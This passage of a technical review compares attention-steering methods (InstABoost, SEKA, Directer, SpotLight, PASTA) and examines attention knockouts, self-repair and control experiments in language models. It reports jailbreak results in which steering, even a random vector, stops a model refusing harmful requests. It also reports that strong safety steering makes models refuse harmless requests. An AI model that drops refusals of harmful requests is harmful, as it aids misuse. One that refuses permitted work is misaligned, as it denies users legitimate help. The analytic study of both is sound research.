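Guardieiro and colleagues also prove that boosting makes the instruction harder to subvert. A hostile addition to the prompt needs a minimum strength to make the model drop an established fact or accept an unsupported one. Boosting raises this minimum by a factor of at least $(rM+n)/(r+n)$, or 1.9 in the example. However, boosting also reduces the weight of every competing rule by the same factor, whether the rule comes from an attacker or the user's question. By this argument, boosting should cause over-steering as well as better compliance. The argument assumes equal logits for all applicable rules,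 which real prompts won't have.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct on 15 tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful responses by type of task. The activation steering row shows the best result from six methods in each column.

| | AI persona | Emotion | Jailbreak | Question answering | Less toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 16.0 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
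| Instruction alone | 86.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Activation steering | 58.5 | 52.7 | 82.5 | 59.0 | 48.0 |
| PASTA | 88.5 | 82.3 | 0.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| SpotLight | 79.0 | 92.7 | 2.5 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| InstABoost | 92.5 | 88.0 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 |

InstABoost differs most from the other attention methods on jailbreaks, where the goal is to make the model comply with harmful requests. It scored 59.4%, but adding a random vector to the model's activations scored 82.5%, the highest of any method. A random vector contains no instruction, so many kinds of disturbance can apparently stop the model from refusing. InstABoost's score is therefore weak evidence that it makes the model follow instructions better.

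Guardieiro and colleagues conclude that InstABoost never performs worse than the instruction alone. The tuning partly guarantees this, because they chose $M$ from a range of 1 to 20 on validation data, and $M = 1$ leaves the model unchanged. By contrast, SpotLight's lowest available target was 0.1, and PASTA's strength was fixed.

### SEKA: amplifying part of the key

SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification) relies on an observation by Li and colleagues: in some heads, a token's key shifts in a consistent direction when the prompt makes that token relevant. They find these directions as follows:

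1. GPT-4o writes pairs of unrelated sentences, each with a question that a word or phrase in the sentence answers. For example, the answer might be "capital" in a sentence about what a portfolio manager allocates.
2. The model reads each sentence alone, after its own question, and after the other sentence's question. The researchers record the keys of the answer tokens in the three cases, $H$, $H^+$ and $H^-$, with one row per token.
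3. In each layer, for each set of keys, they compute the matrices $H^\top H^+/n$ and $H^\top H^-/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. A singular value decomposition splits each matrix into directions and ranks them by how much they contribute.
4. They keep the strongest directions from the first matrix and the weakest from the second. The projections $P^+$ and $P^-$ extract the parts of a key that lie along these directions.

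The question has to come before the sentence because the causal mask would otherwise keep it from affecting the keys.

When a user marks some text, SEKA changes each marked token's key to

$$k'_j = k_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g^+ P^+ k_j + g^- P^- k_j\right)$$

where the gains $g^+$ and $g^-$ set the strength. This changes the attention logit by

$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot (g^+ P^+ k_j + g^- P^- k_j)}{2\sqrt{d_k}}$$

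Unlike SpotLight's bias, this change depends on the query and can be negative. If the query and key point in opposite ways along the chosen directions, a positive gain lowers the attention on the marked token.

SEKA still selects heads, but without testing them on a task. It edits only the sets of keys for which $H^+$ and $H^-$ differ on average by more than a threshold. These are mostly in the middle and late layers. The selection takes one to two minutes.

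A variant called AdaSEKA stores four sets of directions, one from the synthetic sentences and three from the training data of CounterFact, the occupation task and HotpotQA. For each prompt, it compares the query at the last token with the top five directions in each set and combines the sets according to how well each one matches the query. AdaSEKA has two settings to tune instead of four.

The table gives scores for double asterisks, PASTA, SEKA and AdaSEKA, in that order. PASTA's scores are the best from three ways of choosing heads, so some are higher than those in the previous section.

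| Model | CounterFact | Occupation | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7, 97.2, 99.0, 98.9 | 82.9, 89.6, 91.0, 91.9 | 95.8, 95.8, 95.2, 94.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2, 92.7, 99.1, 99.0 | 80.6, 86.3, 88.7, 88.5 | 98.1, 98.9, 98.6, 99.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5, 76.8, 98.9, 99.0 | 90.9, 88.5, 90.3, 91.2 | 98.9, 91.0, 98.7, 99.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 57.6, 78.4, 98.0, 98.7 | 91.0, 82.6, 92.4, 92.9 | 38.9, 67.4, 81.5, 93.8 |
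| Gemma3-12B | 48.7, 68.3, 98.9, 92.5 | 92.9, 94.7, 93.0, 91.1 | 95.8, 68.5, 97.7, 96.9 |

SEKA's advantage over PASTA is clearest on CounterFact, and it also avoids PASTA's severe losses on pronouns.

The learned directions seem to matter less than this success suggests. When Li and colleagues used random directions in the selected heads of Qwen3-4B, the CounterFact score was still 95.0, compared with 45.0 for a plain prompt. On average, a random projection preserves a fixed fraction of the match between query and key, so it also magnifies the existing logit. Head selection mattered more for the pronoun task. Random directions scored 90.4 in the selected heads but 42.0 in all heads, while a plain prompt scored 93.1.

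The tuned gains also make it hard to interpret the directions simply as "relevance". For Gemma3-12B, the best gain was −0.5 for SEKA on the pronoun task and −5 for AdaSEKA on CounterFact. A negative gain can still raise attention if the query and key are opposed along those directions, but these results mean that amplifying the directions isn't always the right edit.

### Directer: checking every step

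Directer, by Kang and Kim, multiplies the whole key of each instruction token by 100. This also multiplies its attention logits by 100, so a logit of 0.5 becomes 50 and one of −0.5 becomes −50. A head therefore gives the instruction either nearly all its attention or almost none. This fits the finding by Kang and Kim that the factor works like an on/off switch, with similar accuracy for any value from 10 to 100,000. They instead control the strength through the number of edited layers, and they check the result before generating each token:

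1. Run the model without the edit and record the next-token probabilities $p$.
2. If the second most likely token is less than half as likely as the first, keep the unedited prediction.
3. Otherwise, run the model with scaled keys in all layers and find its new top token.
4. Accept the edited prediction if $p$ gives the new top token at least half the probability of the original one.
5. If it doesn't, edit only the more influential half of the layers and try again. If even a single layer fails the test, use the unedited prediction.

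Suppose the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Directer can switch from the first to the second, but not to the third. If the top two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, it doesn't attempt a switch. Directer can't override a confident prediction, but when the top probabilities are close, it can favor the token that better follows the instruction, and many such choices can change a whole response.

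Directer ranks the layers by scaling the keys in one layer at a time and measuring how much this changes the inputs and outputs of attention throughout the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average of two IFEval scores was 77.5% for a plain prompt and 81.8% with Directer. The average dropped to 80.2% when the layers were in random order and to 79.0% when the ranking was reversed.

Scaling the keys of random prompt tokens instead of those of the instruction raised the score to 79.2%, about 40% of Directer's gain. Some of those random tokens may have belonged to the instruction, and the result varied by about a point between runs. Even so, part of Directer's improvement may come from disturbing the model's close decisions in general rather than from attention to the instruction.

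### Over-steering

All the comparisons of these methods come from papers that introduce one of them, and none compares InstABoost, SEKA and Directer with one another. Kang and Kim's test of SpotLight is the closest to an outside check, although they were presenting a rival method. SpotLight's code wasn't public, so they re-implemented it and tried it on Llama 3.1 8B with a target of 0.3, which they took to be the recommended setting. This hurt performance, so they searched for a better value on IFEval and used 0.1 for their main comparisons. The last two columns come from grade-school math problems with a required output format.

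| Method | All instructions followed, IFEval (%) | Correct format (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 73.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Asterisks | 75.3 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| Worked examples | 74.8 | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 59.7 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 76.3 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| Directer | 78.8 | 99.1 | 86.9 |

With a target of 0.3, the model nearly always produced the right format but solved fewer than half as many problems. Venkateswaran and Contractor had used 0.3 in a demonstration, but in their experiments they chose a target between 0.1 and 0.4 for each task. They concluded that the best value depends on the task and the desired behavior.

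The two papers' results differ more on how much SpotLight helps. Venkateswaran and Contractor report that it raised Llama 3.1 8B's IFEval score from 42% to 51%. Kang and Kim report that the same model scored 73.5% without steering and 76.3% with the tuned version. Both papers rewrote the prompts to separate the instructions from the task, and Kang and Kim found that their rewriting hardly changed the unsteered model's score. It is unclear why Venkateswaran and Contractor's baseline was lower, but it left SpotLight much more room for improvement.

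Over-steering also affects safety instructions. When Venkateswaran and Contractor told models to refuse harmful requests, higher SpotLight targets led to more correct refusals, but the models also refused more of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

Guardieiro and colleagues had a language model rate the fluency and relevance of steered responses on scales from 0 to 2. Strong activation steering lowers fluency until the text becomes repetitive or meaningless, while strong attention steering more often lowers relevance. For example, they instructed the steered model to sound sad and asked it to define art. With a SpotLight target of 0.2, the response was sad and relevant, but with a target of 0.4, the model only described its sadness and scored 0 for relevance. InstABoost remained relevant at $M = 19$, although its fluency score fell to 1, from 2 at $M = 3$.

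The table of shares above suggests that this is because SpotLight pulls attention toward the instruction even in heads that normally attend to the question, whereas InstABoost mainly affects heads that already attend to the instruction. But $M = 19$ and a target of 0.4 aren't equally strong edits in any clear sense, so the comparison would be more convincing if both edits moved the same total amount of attention.

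Directer limits the damage by rejecting unlikely tokens. On IFEval, a language model rated Directer's text at 4.40 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for plain prompts, 4.33 for tuned SpotLight and 4.24 for tuned PASTA. Adding Directer's acceptance test to the original versions of PASTA and SpotLight recovered much of the performance they had lost, so the test is useful even without Directer's key scaling.

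### Long conversations and documents

A model's attention to its instructions tends to fade over a long conversation. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested this with 300 five-turn conversations that gave all the instructions at the start. Accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% over the five turns without steering and by 9.3% with SpotLight. Repeating the instructions at every turn reduced the drop without steering to about 5%, and combining repetition with SpotLight improved results further.

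Language models also tend to miss information in the middle of long inputs. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Applying SEKA to roughly the fifth through 25th passages improved accuracy there, and with a suitable number of edited heads, accuracy became about equal across positions. Applying it to all 30 passages tended to help at the beginning or end and sometimes made the middle worse. PASTA generally did worse than no steering in both cases. Steering the middle passages doesn't require knowing which one contains the answer, but it favors that region, so a user has to tune it to avoid losing accuracy elsewhere.

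On tasks with several documents, Directer raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 40.9 to 51.7, while tuned SpotLight lowered it to 38.8. Kang and Kim left out the longest inputs, some of which exceed 100,000 tokens, because they didn't fit in memory.

### Where prompting does as well

In the tests by Guardieiro and colleagues, no steering method beat a plain instruction at answering questions or reducing toxicity. InstABoost's lead on AI personas was 6.5 points, not much larger than the uncertainty. Apart from jailbreaks, its clearest advantage over prompting was in expressing emotions.

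Prompting is also competitive with SEKA on several tasks. On the pronoun task, prompting with double asterisks scored within a point of SEKA for all three Qwen3 models, and on the occupation task it did so for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. Steering has a much clearer advantage on CounterFact, where a model given a plain prompt doesn't clearly favor either of two conflicting facts, and on the pronoun task with Gemma3-4B, where asterisks didn't help.

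On the math problems, Directer did much better than a plain prompt or asterisks, but worked examples gave almost the same results as Directer. They also did slightly better than Directer on IFEval with Qwen2.5 3B (67.8 against 67.1). Examples take up space in the prompt and someone has to write them, but they work with any model, including those whose internals users can't access.

### Speed and setup

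The methods differ considerably in what they require before and during use.

| Method | Preparation | Standard fused kernels | Cost while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Head search, about 2 hours | No | 1.58 seconds per prompt, up from 0.55 |
| SpotLight | Choose a target | No | 3–33% more time in its own tests |
| InstABoost | Choose a multiplier | If they accept a bias | One addition per marked logit |
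| SEKA | Learn directions, select heads, tune four settings | Yes | 0.58 seconds per prompt, up from 0.55 |
| AdaSEKA | Learn four sets of directions, tune two settings | Yes | 0.82 seconds per prompt, up from 0.55 |
| Directer | None; ranks layers for each prompt | Yes | About 16% lower throughput |

The times in seconds come from a test by Li and colleagues with Qwen3-8B and prompts of about 4,400 tokens. In batches of ten, PASTA raised peak memory from 27.6 to 50.8 gigabytes and AdaSEKA raised it to 43.2, while SEKA added only 0.03. The other figures come from different models and hardware. SpotLight may be slower than its original tests suggest, since Kang and Kim's re-implementation of it had less than half of Directer's throughput.

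SpotLight has to compute the attention weights twice, once to find the current share and again after adding the bias. InstABoost's bias is the same everywhere, so a developer can write $\log M$ into an additive mask without reading the attention weights. That probably makes InstABoost the easiest of these methods to add to an existing system.

All of these methods depend on identifying which tokens to emphasize. For IFEval, Venkateswaran and Contractor used a language model to rewrite the prompts so that the instructions formed a separate list, as did Kang and Kim. Ordinary prompts often mix instructions with the task itself. Kang and Kim report that Directer still helps when a simple automatic method locates the instructions.

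## Necessity, redundancy and matched controls

Steering a set of heads can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally use those heads, and blocking an edge it does use can leave the answer unchanged. It therefore helps to distinguish three properties of a route. A route is necessary if blocking it damages the answer, sufficient if the answer stays the same when every competing route is blocked, and steerable if forcing attention through it changes the answer.

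### What a knockout estimates

Let $e$ be a set of edges and $y$ a score for the right answer, such as the logit difference. A knockout estimates

$$\mathrm{TE}(e) = y(e \text{ blocked, everything downstream recomputed}) - y(\text{unedited})$$

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call this the total effect in *The Hydra Effect*. To measure the direct effect, they instead hold all later heads and MLPs at their outputs from the unedited run, so the change reaches the final scores only through the residual stream. An edge can have a direct effect only if its query position is the last token, because content at any other position has to pass through another head to reach the last token.

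The total effect measures what one particular edit does while all other routes stay open. A large effect means that the answer depends on the edited edges under those conditions, but not necessarily that those edges carry the answer, since a head may also need them to determine where to attend.

### Two routes that each suffice

Suppose that two heads read the company's name in "Beats Music is owned by". Each passes on a signal of 1, and a later MLP needs only one of them to recognize the company. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two signals, the MLP adds

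$$y = 4 \min(1,\; r_1 + r_2)$$

to the logit difference between "Apple" and "Google". With both routes open, the sum is 2, the minimum is 1, and $y = 4$. Blocking the first route leaves a sum of 1, so $y$ is still 4, and the same happens with the second. Blocking both gives 0. The two single knockouts would suggest that neither route matters, although together they account for the whole answer.

The table compares this case with two other ways of combining the same routes.

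| How the routes combine | None blocked | First blocked | Second blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Their contributions add | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The answer needs both | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The losses from single knockouts add up to the joint loss only in the second row. In the first row they sum to 0 although the joint loss is 4, and in the third row they sum to 8. A large drop therefore doesn't measure a route's share of the answer, because two routes can each appear to account for 100% of it.

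Blocking both routes distinguishes the first row from the case where neither route matters. Researchers can also block all candidate routes and reopen them one at a time to test sufficiency. Niwa and colleagues did this for the year in a prompt, and Kim and colleagues did something similar for video models. Trying every combination is rarely possible, since 20 candidate routes have 190 pairs and over a million subsets.

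### Direct and relayed routes

One of the two routes may be direct, while the other may pass through a token in between, such as "owned". Three knockouts distinguish the main possibilities: blocking "by" from attending to "Music", blocking the tokens in between from attending to "Music", and applying both blocks at once.

If only the first knockout does harm, the direct route is necessary. If only the second does, the model relies on the relay, as many vision-language models rely on the question tokens to pass on information from the image. If neither does harm alone but the two together do, either route suffices. All three knockouts should cover every layer, because information may otherwise pass through the layers left unblocked.

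It is better to cut a relay at its first link. Blocking "by" from reading "owned" would stop the name from passing through, but it would also remove the relation, which the model needs for other reasons. Blocking "owned" from reading "Music" also stops the name, but still lets "by" read the relation from "owned".

### Self-repair

In the example, the second route was active all along, but some components change their contribution when an earlier one is removed. The backup heads that *Interpretability in the Wild* found in GPT-2 small do this when researchers remove the name movers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

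McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together offset about 70% of the drop in the logit. Replacing a middle layer that directly adds 1 to the answer's logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.3.

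They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. An earlier suggestion was that models learn it from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't required.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing the head lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

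"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found that later components compensate for a removed attention head in several model families, but this self-repair was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, later components might offset almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, where removing the head therefore improved the prediction. An average over many prompts can hide both cases.

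Part of the effect comes from normalization. Before computing the output scores, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component changes, the logit $z$ of the right token changes by

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

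If the logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets over a third of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda attribute about 30% of self-repair to normalization, a figure they regard as rough.

Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what the head writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons varied from prompt to prompt.

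All these experiments replaced the outputs of heads or layers, not attention weights. Attention knockout also changes a head's output, so it can cause the same responses. It probably disturbs normalization less than setting the output to zero does, because the remaining attention weights are renormalized and the head still outputs a full weighted average of the remaining values.

Knockouts are still useful despite self-repair, though it makes small effects hard to interpret. Rushing and Nanda point out that components vary enormously in importance, so an important head usually still stands out after partial repair. Researchers are more likely to misjudge heads near the cutoff for importance, especially if later components compensate for some of them more than for others.

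### Whether components switch on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that offset an ablation already oppose the signal in the unedited model, and that removing the signal only releases this opposition. The term "backup" suggests instead a component that is idle until something breaks.

They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for over half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to different strengths $\lambda$. A value of 1 is the unedited state, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neurons the value they take on the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict:

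$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component's contribution falls as the signal grows. For example, if $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, the component contributes 0 in the unedited model and 1 when the signal is gone. It follows the same rule in both cases, even though it looks like a dormant backup that switched on when the signal was removed.

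Of the 81 testable later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. In the name-copying circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten reachable heads also followed the law, and all seven opposed the signal.

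This is good evidence that some apparent backups are already active before any edit, but weaker evidence for a single explanation of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output weights favor or suppress words for truth and falsity, and they tested mostly one task. Many smooth responses look linear over a short range, and the responses they measured leveled off beyond $\lambda = -1$. Rushing and Nanda, who found self-repair too irregular for one simple rule, studied ordinary text of every kind.

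The edits changed neurons and fixed directions in the weights, not attention weights. Removing a signal from the keys or queries can make later heads attend elsewhere, and the softmax makes such shifts nonlinear. A linear law for neurons may therefore not hold for attention edges.

### Finding the backups

Whatever causes it, compensation can hide a route from anyone who tests one component at a time. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in the unedited model: the same activation, the same gradient, and no effect when removed. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each candidate twice, once in the normal model and once after removing a known set of heads $\mathcal{S}$. The score is the growth in its effect:

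$$\mathrm{comp}_u(\mathcal{S}) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } \mathcal{S}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures how strongly removing head $u$ changes the output distribution. In the example with two sufficient routes, removing the second route scores 0 on its own but has its full effect once the first is closed. The method needs two extra measurements per candidate, so the number of measurements grows in proportion to the number of heads instead of the number of pairs.

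For the name-copying circuit, the researchers removed the three main heads and ranked the other 141. A random known backup head ranked above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the unedited model. When they instead removed 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the main heads for depth and for the damage their removal caused, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the edit disrupts the model.

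One experiment tested whether the top eight heads do the repair by removing the main heads and freezing these eight at their normal outputs, so that their outputs couldn't change in response. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when random heads were frozen instead.

Results outside this circuit are weaker. Across four kinds of mechanism, the scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a starting set of heads, so it can't find a redundant pair if both members are unknown. Gong and colleagues remove whole heads, but the same comparison would work for edges, by blocking the main route and then looking for edges whose knockout does more harm than before.

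### Steerable heads and necessary heads

PASTA's head search selects heads by whether steering them helps. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested whether this kind of evidence identifies the heads a model needs. They steered and blocked the same sets of heads, working mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model.

They first found heads that attend to the part of an image a question refers to. The search had three settings:

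- The question either gave a position ("What is happening in the third panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck").
- The researchers read attention from the last token of the prompt, from the tokens of the question, or from the generated answer.
- The images were comic panels or photographs.

Each of the 12 combinations gave a set of 100 heads. Two halves of the same data gave nearly identical sets, but changing only where attention was read from replaced about half the heads in a set.

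For the steering test, the model saw four photographs in a grid and chose among four answers, one for each photograph. The researchers added 10,000 to the attention logits of the image tokens in one cell and subtracted 10,000 from those in the other cells. The score is the probability of the right answer $c$ with attention on its own cell minus the probability with attention on the cell of a wrong answer $d$:

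$$\mathrm{steering}(S) = P(c \mid S \to c) - P(c \mid S \to d)$$

General damage from the edit largely cancels out because both runs contain it. The necessity test stopped the same heads from attending to any image token and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. It then subtracted the near-zero fall for an unrelated photograph.

Each set of heads was compared with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. The table gives two values per cell, one for heads found with comics and one for heads found with photographs.

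| Question, and where attention was read | Steering, chosen heads | Steering, average of random sets | Necessity, chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, last token | −0.003, 0.159 | −0.039, 0.092 | −0.009, −0.002 |
| Position, question | 0.139, 0.169 | 0.061, −0.056 | 0.043, 0.036 |
| Position, answer | 0.033, 0.073 | −0.079, 0.025 | 0.017, 0.038 |
| Object, last token | −0.303, −0.132 | 0.303, 0.257 | 0.002, −0.002 |
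| Object, question | 0.173, 0.148 | −0.086, 0.147 | 0.116, 0.126 |
| Object, answer | 0.078, 0.102 | 0.173, 0.084 | 0.030, 0.010 |

No chosen set of heads steered reliably better than its random sets. Single random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, and neither the heads' layers nor how much the heads normally attend to images explained the spread. Two earlier papers on image heads each used only one random set for comparison. With this much variation, a single random set could have made almost any chosen set look special or useless.

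The random sets scored almost exactly zero for necessity. Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 random sets for each of the two sets in the "object, question" row, and the chosen heads scored 17 and 19 standard deviations above the random average, partly because the random sets' scores hardly vary. Without the chosen heads, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.995 to about 0.88, so the model still usually answered correctly.

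Several checks support the necessity result. Blocking the 100 heads that attend most to images had no effect, nor did blocking 100 heads that attend mostly to the first token. Blocking 400 random heads scored only 0.025. A stricter test compared hiding the right cell from the heads with hiding a wrong one. In that test, the two sets removed about half of the largest possible effect. The damage came entirely from blocking the heads at the question and option tokens. Blocking them at the last token alone did nothing, which fits the evidence that question tokens relay what the image shows.

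The steering result depends on the strength of the bias. Adding 10,000 to a logit sends all of a head's attention to the chosen cell, so almost any head can pass on something about the image. In a small follow-up with a bias of 3, which multiplies a weight by about 20 before renormalization, the two sets scored 0.87 and 0.79, while their random sets averaged −0.10 and 0.20. This suggests that weak steering may be more selective than strong steering, but each comparison used only five random sets, which is too few to settle the question.

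The blocking result also held in two other Qwen models, though the effect was less than half as large. In five other models, every set of heads found from question or answer tokens was more necessary than its random set. Heads found from the last token were mostly unnecessary, but in Qwen3.5-9B they mattered as much as the others.

### Control edges

One control applies the knockout to randomly chosen heads. Another keeps the same heads but blocks different edges. The more similar these edges are to the ones under study, the fewer alternative explanations remain.

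In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) studied questions such as who should speak about Feng Shui at a festival, with a Chinese person, a Caucasian American and "either" as the options. They measured how much more a model leaned toward picking a person when one of the people belonged to the culture associated with the item than when neither did. They then looked for heads whose attention from the identities to the item differed between the two cases, and found two or three in each of four models.

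Blocking these heads from reading the item at the associated identity weakened the preference by 12–24% in the instruction-tuned models, while blocking them from reading it at the other identity strengthened the preference by 5–6%. Both edits remove an edge from an identity to the same words, in the same heads and prompt, so general disruption of these heads can't explain the opposite results. The researchers also blocked the associated edge in 400 random sets of heads from the same layers, 100 per model, and none had as large an effect.

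The control edges may still carry less attention than the edge between the associated identity and the item, because the search favored heads whose attention responds to the association. Blocking the associated identity's edge would then be a larger edit. Matching or reporting the attention removed would address this. Floro and Benedetto also acknowledge some circularity, as they selected and tested the heads on the same distinction. They call the measured drop a lower bound because self-repair can hide part of an effect, but that claim is too strong, since disruption from the edit can also add to the drop.

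Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, compared more kinds of edges. Their model, Laya, is a 28-layer encoder that reads a text, a question and several options. Each option has a name and a description, and is preceded by a marker token that produces the option's score. To test whether the model relies on the name or the description, they paired the names with the wrong descriptions. A fine-tuned version still picked the option with the right name for 66.9% of 320 questions.

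The table shows how often it did so when the researchers blocked one kind of edge at a time in every head. For the controls, they moved a four-layer window through the model, and the table gives the largest change in any window.

| Blocked edges | Share that followed the name |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| Marker reading its own name, layers 14–17 | 16.2% |
| Marker reading its own description, layers 14–17 | 86.2% |
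| Marker reading the question | changed by at most 2.8 points |
| Marker reading the text | changed by at most 1.6 points |
| Marker reading other options | changed by at most 5.9 points |
| Name reading its description | changed by at most 5.0 points |
| Description reading its name | changed by at most 2.5 points |
| Options reading one another | changed by at most 5.6 points |

Blocking the markers' attention to the question removed more attention than blocking their attention to their own names, but had far less effect. In the middle layers, the markers' attention to the question averaged 27%, while their attention to their own names was only about 12% even in the layers where it was highest. Blocking the edges between names and descriptions in all layers made little difference, so information about the name doesn't need to pass through the description to reach the marker.

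With the original names, accuracy was 90.3% before blocking the name edges and 90.0% afterward. This rules out general damage, but it doesn't show that the name is irrelevant in normal use. When the name and description agree, either is usually enough, as in the first example of this section. Swapping the names reveals the dependence on the name because the two then disagree.

Khan and colleagues avoided some of the circularity by choosing the layers on two sets of options and testing them on two others, where the share fell from 75.0% to 19.4%. They had also written down their predictions beforehand, and had wrongly expected the model to read names in the first third of its layers.

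The results also show why intervening on single components is a poor test of redundancy. Blocking the name edges in one layer lowered the share by at most 41 points, and removing one head lowered it by at most 9. Removing the 40 most influential heads lowered the share to 41% on the held-out sets, but cut accuracy with the original names to 75%. Those heads evidently have other functions, which blocking selected edges leaves intact.

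Another version of Laya, trained with shuffled names, followed the name on only 11.2% of questions. Blocking its name edges lowered this to 4.7%, while blocking its description edges raised it to 55.9%. The model still read the names in the same layers, but training had added a stronger route from the descriptions that normally outweighed them, so blocking the name edges alone had little effect.

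### What to report

A paper that uses attention edits to claim that a model relies on a route should give enough detail for readers to judge the alternatives:

- The query positions, key positions, heads and layers of the blocked edges, and whether the edit renormalizes the remaining weights.
- How much attention the edit removed, and the same figure for the control edges.
- Results for similar edges that the hypothesis says shouldn't matter, and for many random sets of heads from the same layers.
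- The effect of blocking the most plausible alternative routes, both separately and together with the main one.
- Which data the researchers used to choose the heads or layers, and which they used to test them.
- For steering, results at several strengths, including weak ones.

The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the chosen one, Kadir and Sonntag compute the p-value as

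$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048. That is just under the usual 0.05 threshold for a single test, but with 12 tests and a standard correction, the best result needs a p-value below about 0.0042. This takes at least 239 random sets, which is why they drew 250 for their two strongest results. Papers should also show the spread of the random scores, because single draws can be as large as the effect being explained even when the average is near zero.

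## Attention patterns the model would not produce by itself

An attention edit puts the model in a state that its own queries and keys did not produce. If no natural input leads to that state, it is off-distribution, and later layers may respond to it in ways they never respond to real text. The answer can then change for reasons unrelated to how the unedited model works. Matched controls can show that an effect belongs to particular edges or heads, but they can't show that the model was working normally when the effect occurred.

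### Unusual weights, outputs and combinations

An edit can produce an unusual row of attention weights, an unusual head output, or an unusual combination of that output with those of other heads. The head from the earlier examples illustrates the first two. It puts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on a sink, a target and another token, whose values are 0, 2 and 1 respectively, so it outputs 0.7. Suppose that on ordinary text its output is always between 0 and 1.2.

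If a researcher overwrites the weights with 0.35, 0.05 and 0.6, the output is still 0.7. The head might never produce these weights itself, but later components receive only the weighted sum, so the rest of the model runs exactly as before. Blocking the sink raises the output to 1.75, well outside the normal range.

For the third level, suppose that two heads have outputs $r_1$ and $r_2$ between 0 and 1 that are never both high, because one head responds to singular subjects and the other to plural ones. A later neuron computes $\max(0,\; r_1 + r_2 - 1.5)$. On natural text the sum never exceeds 1, so the neuron outputs 0. Steering both heads to 1 makes it output 0.5. A researcher who checks each head alone will see an ordinary output, even though the two values never occur together on natural text.

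Renormalization limits how large a head's output can be after an attention edit. The weights still sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of the prompt's value vectors and, before the output matrix, can't be longer than the longest of them. Edits that write directly into the residual stream have no such limit. But if a head normally attends mostly to a sink token, moving its attention to an ordinary token may still produce an output far larger than usual.

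### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, developed a theory of when such states matter. Divergence is harmless if later computation ignores it. For example, adding a vector $v$ before a matrix $W$ has no effect if $Wv = 0$. The same idea extends to any function $\psi$, such as all the remaining layers of a model. Over a set of states $X$, the changes that $\psi$ ignores are

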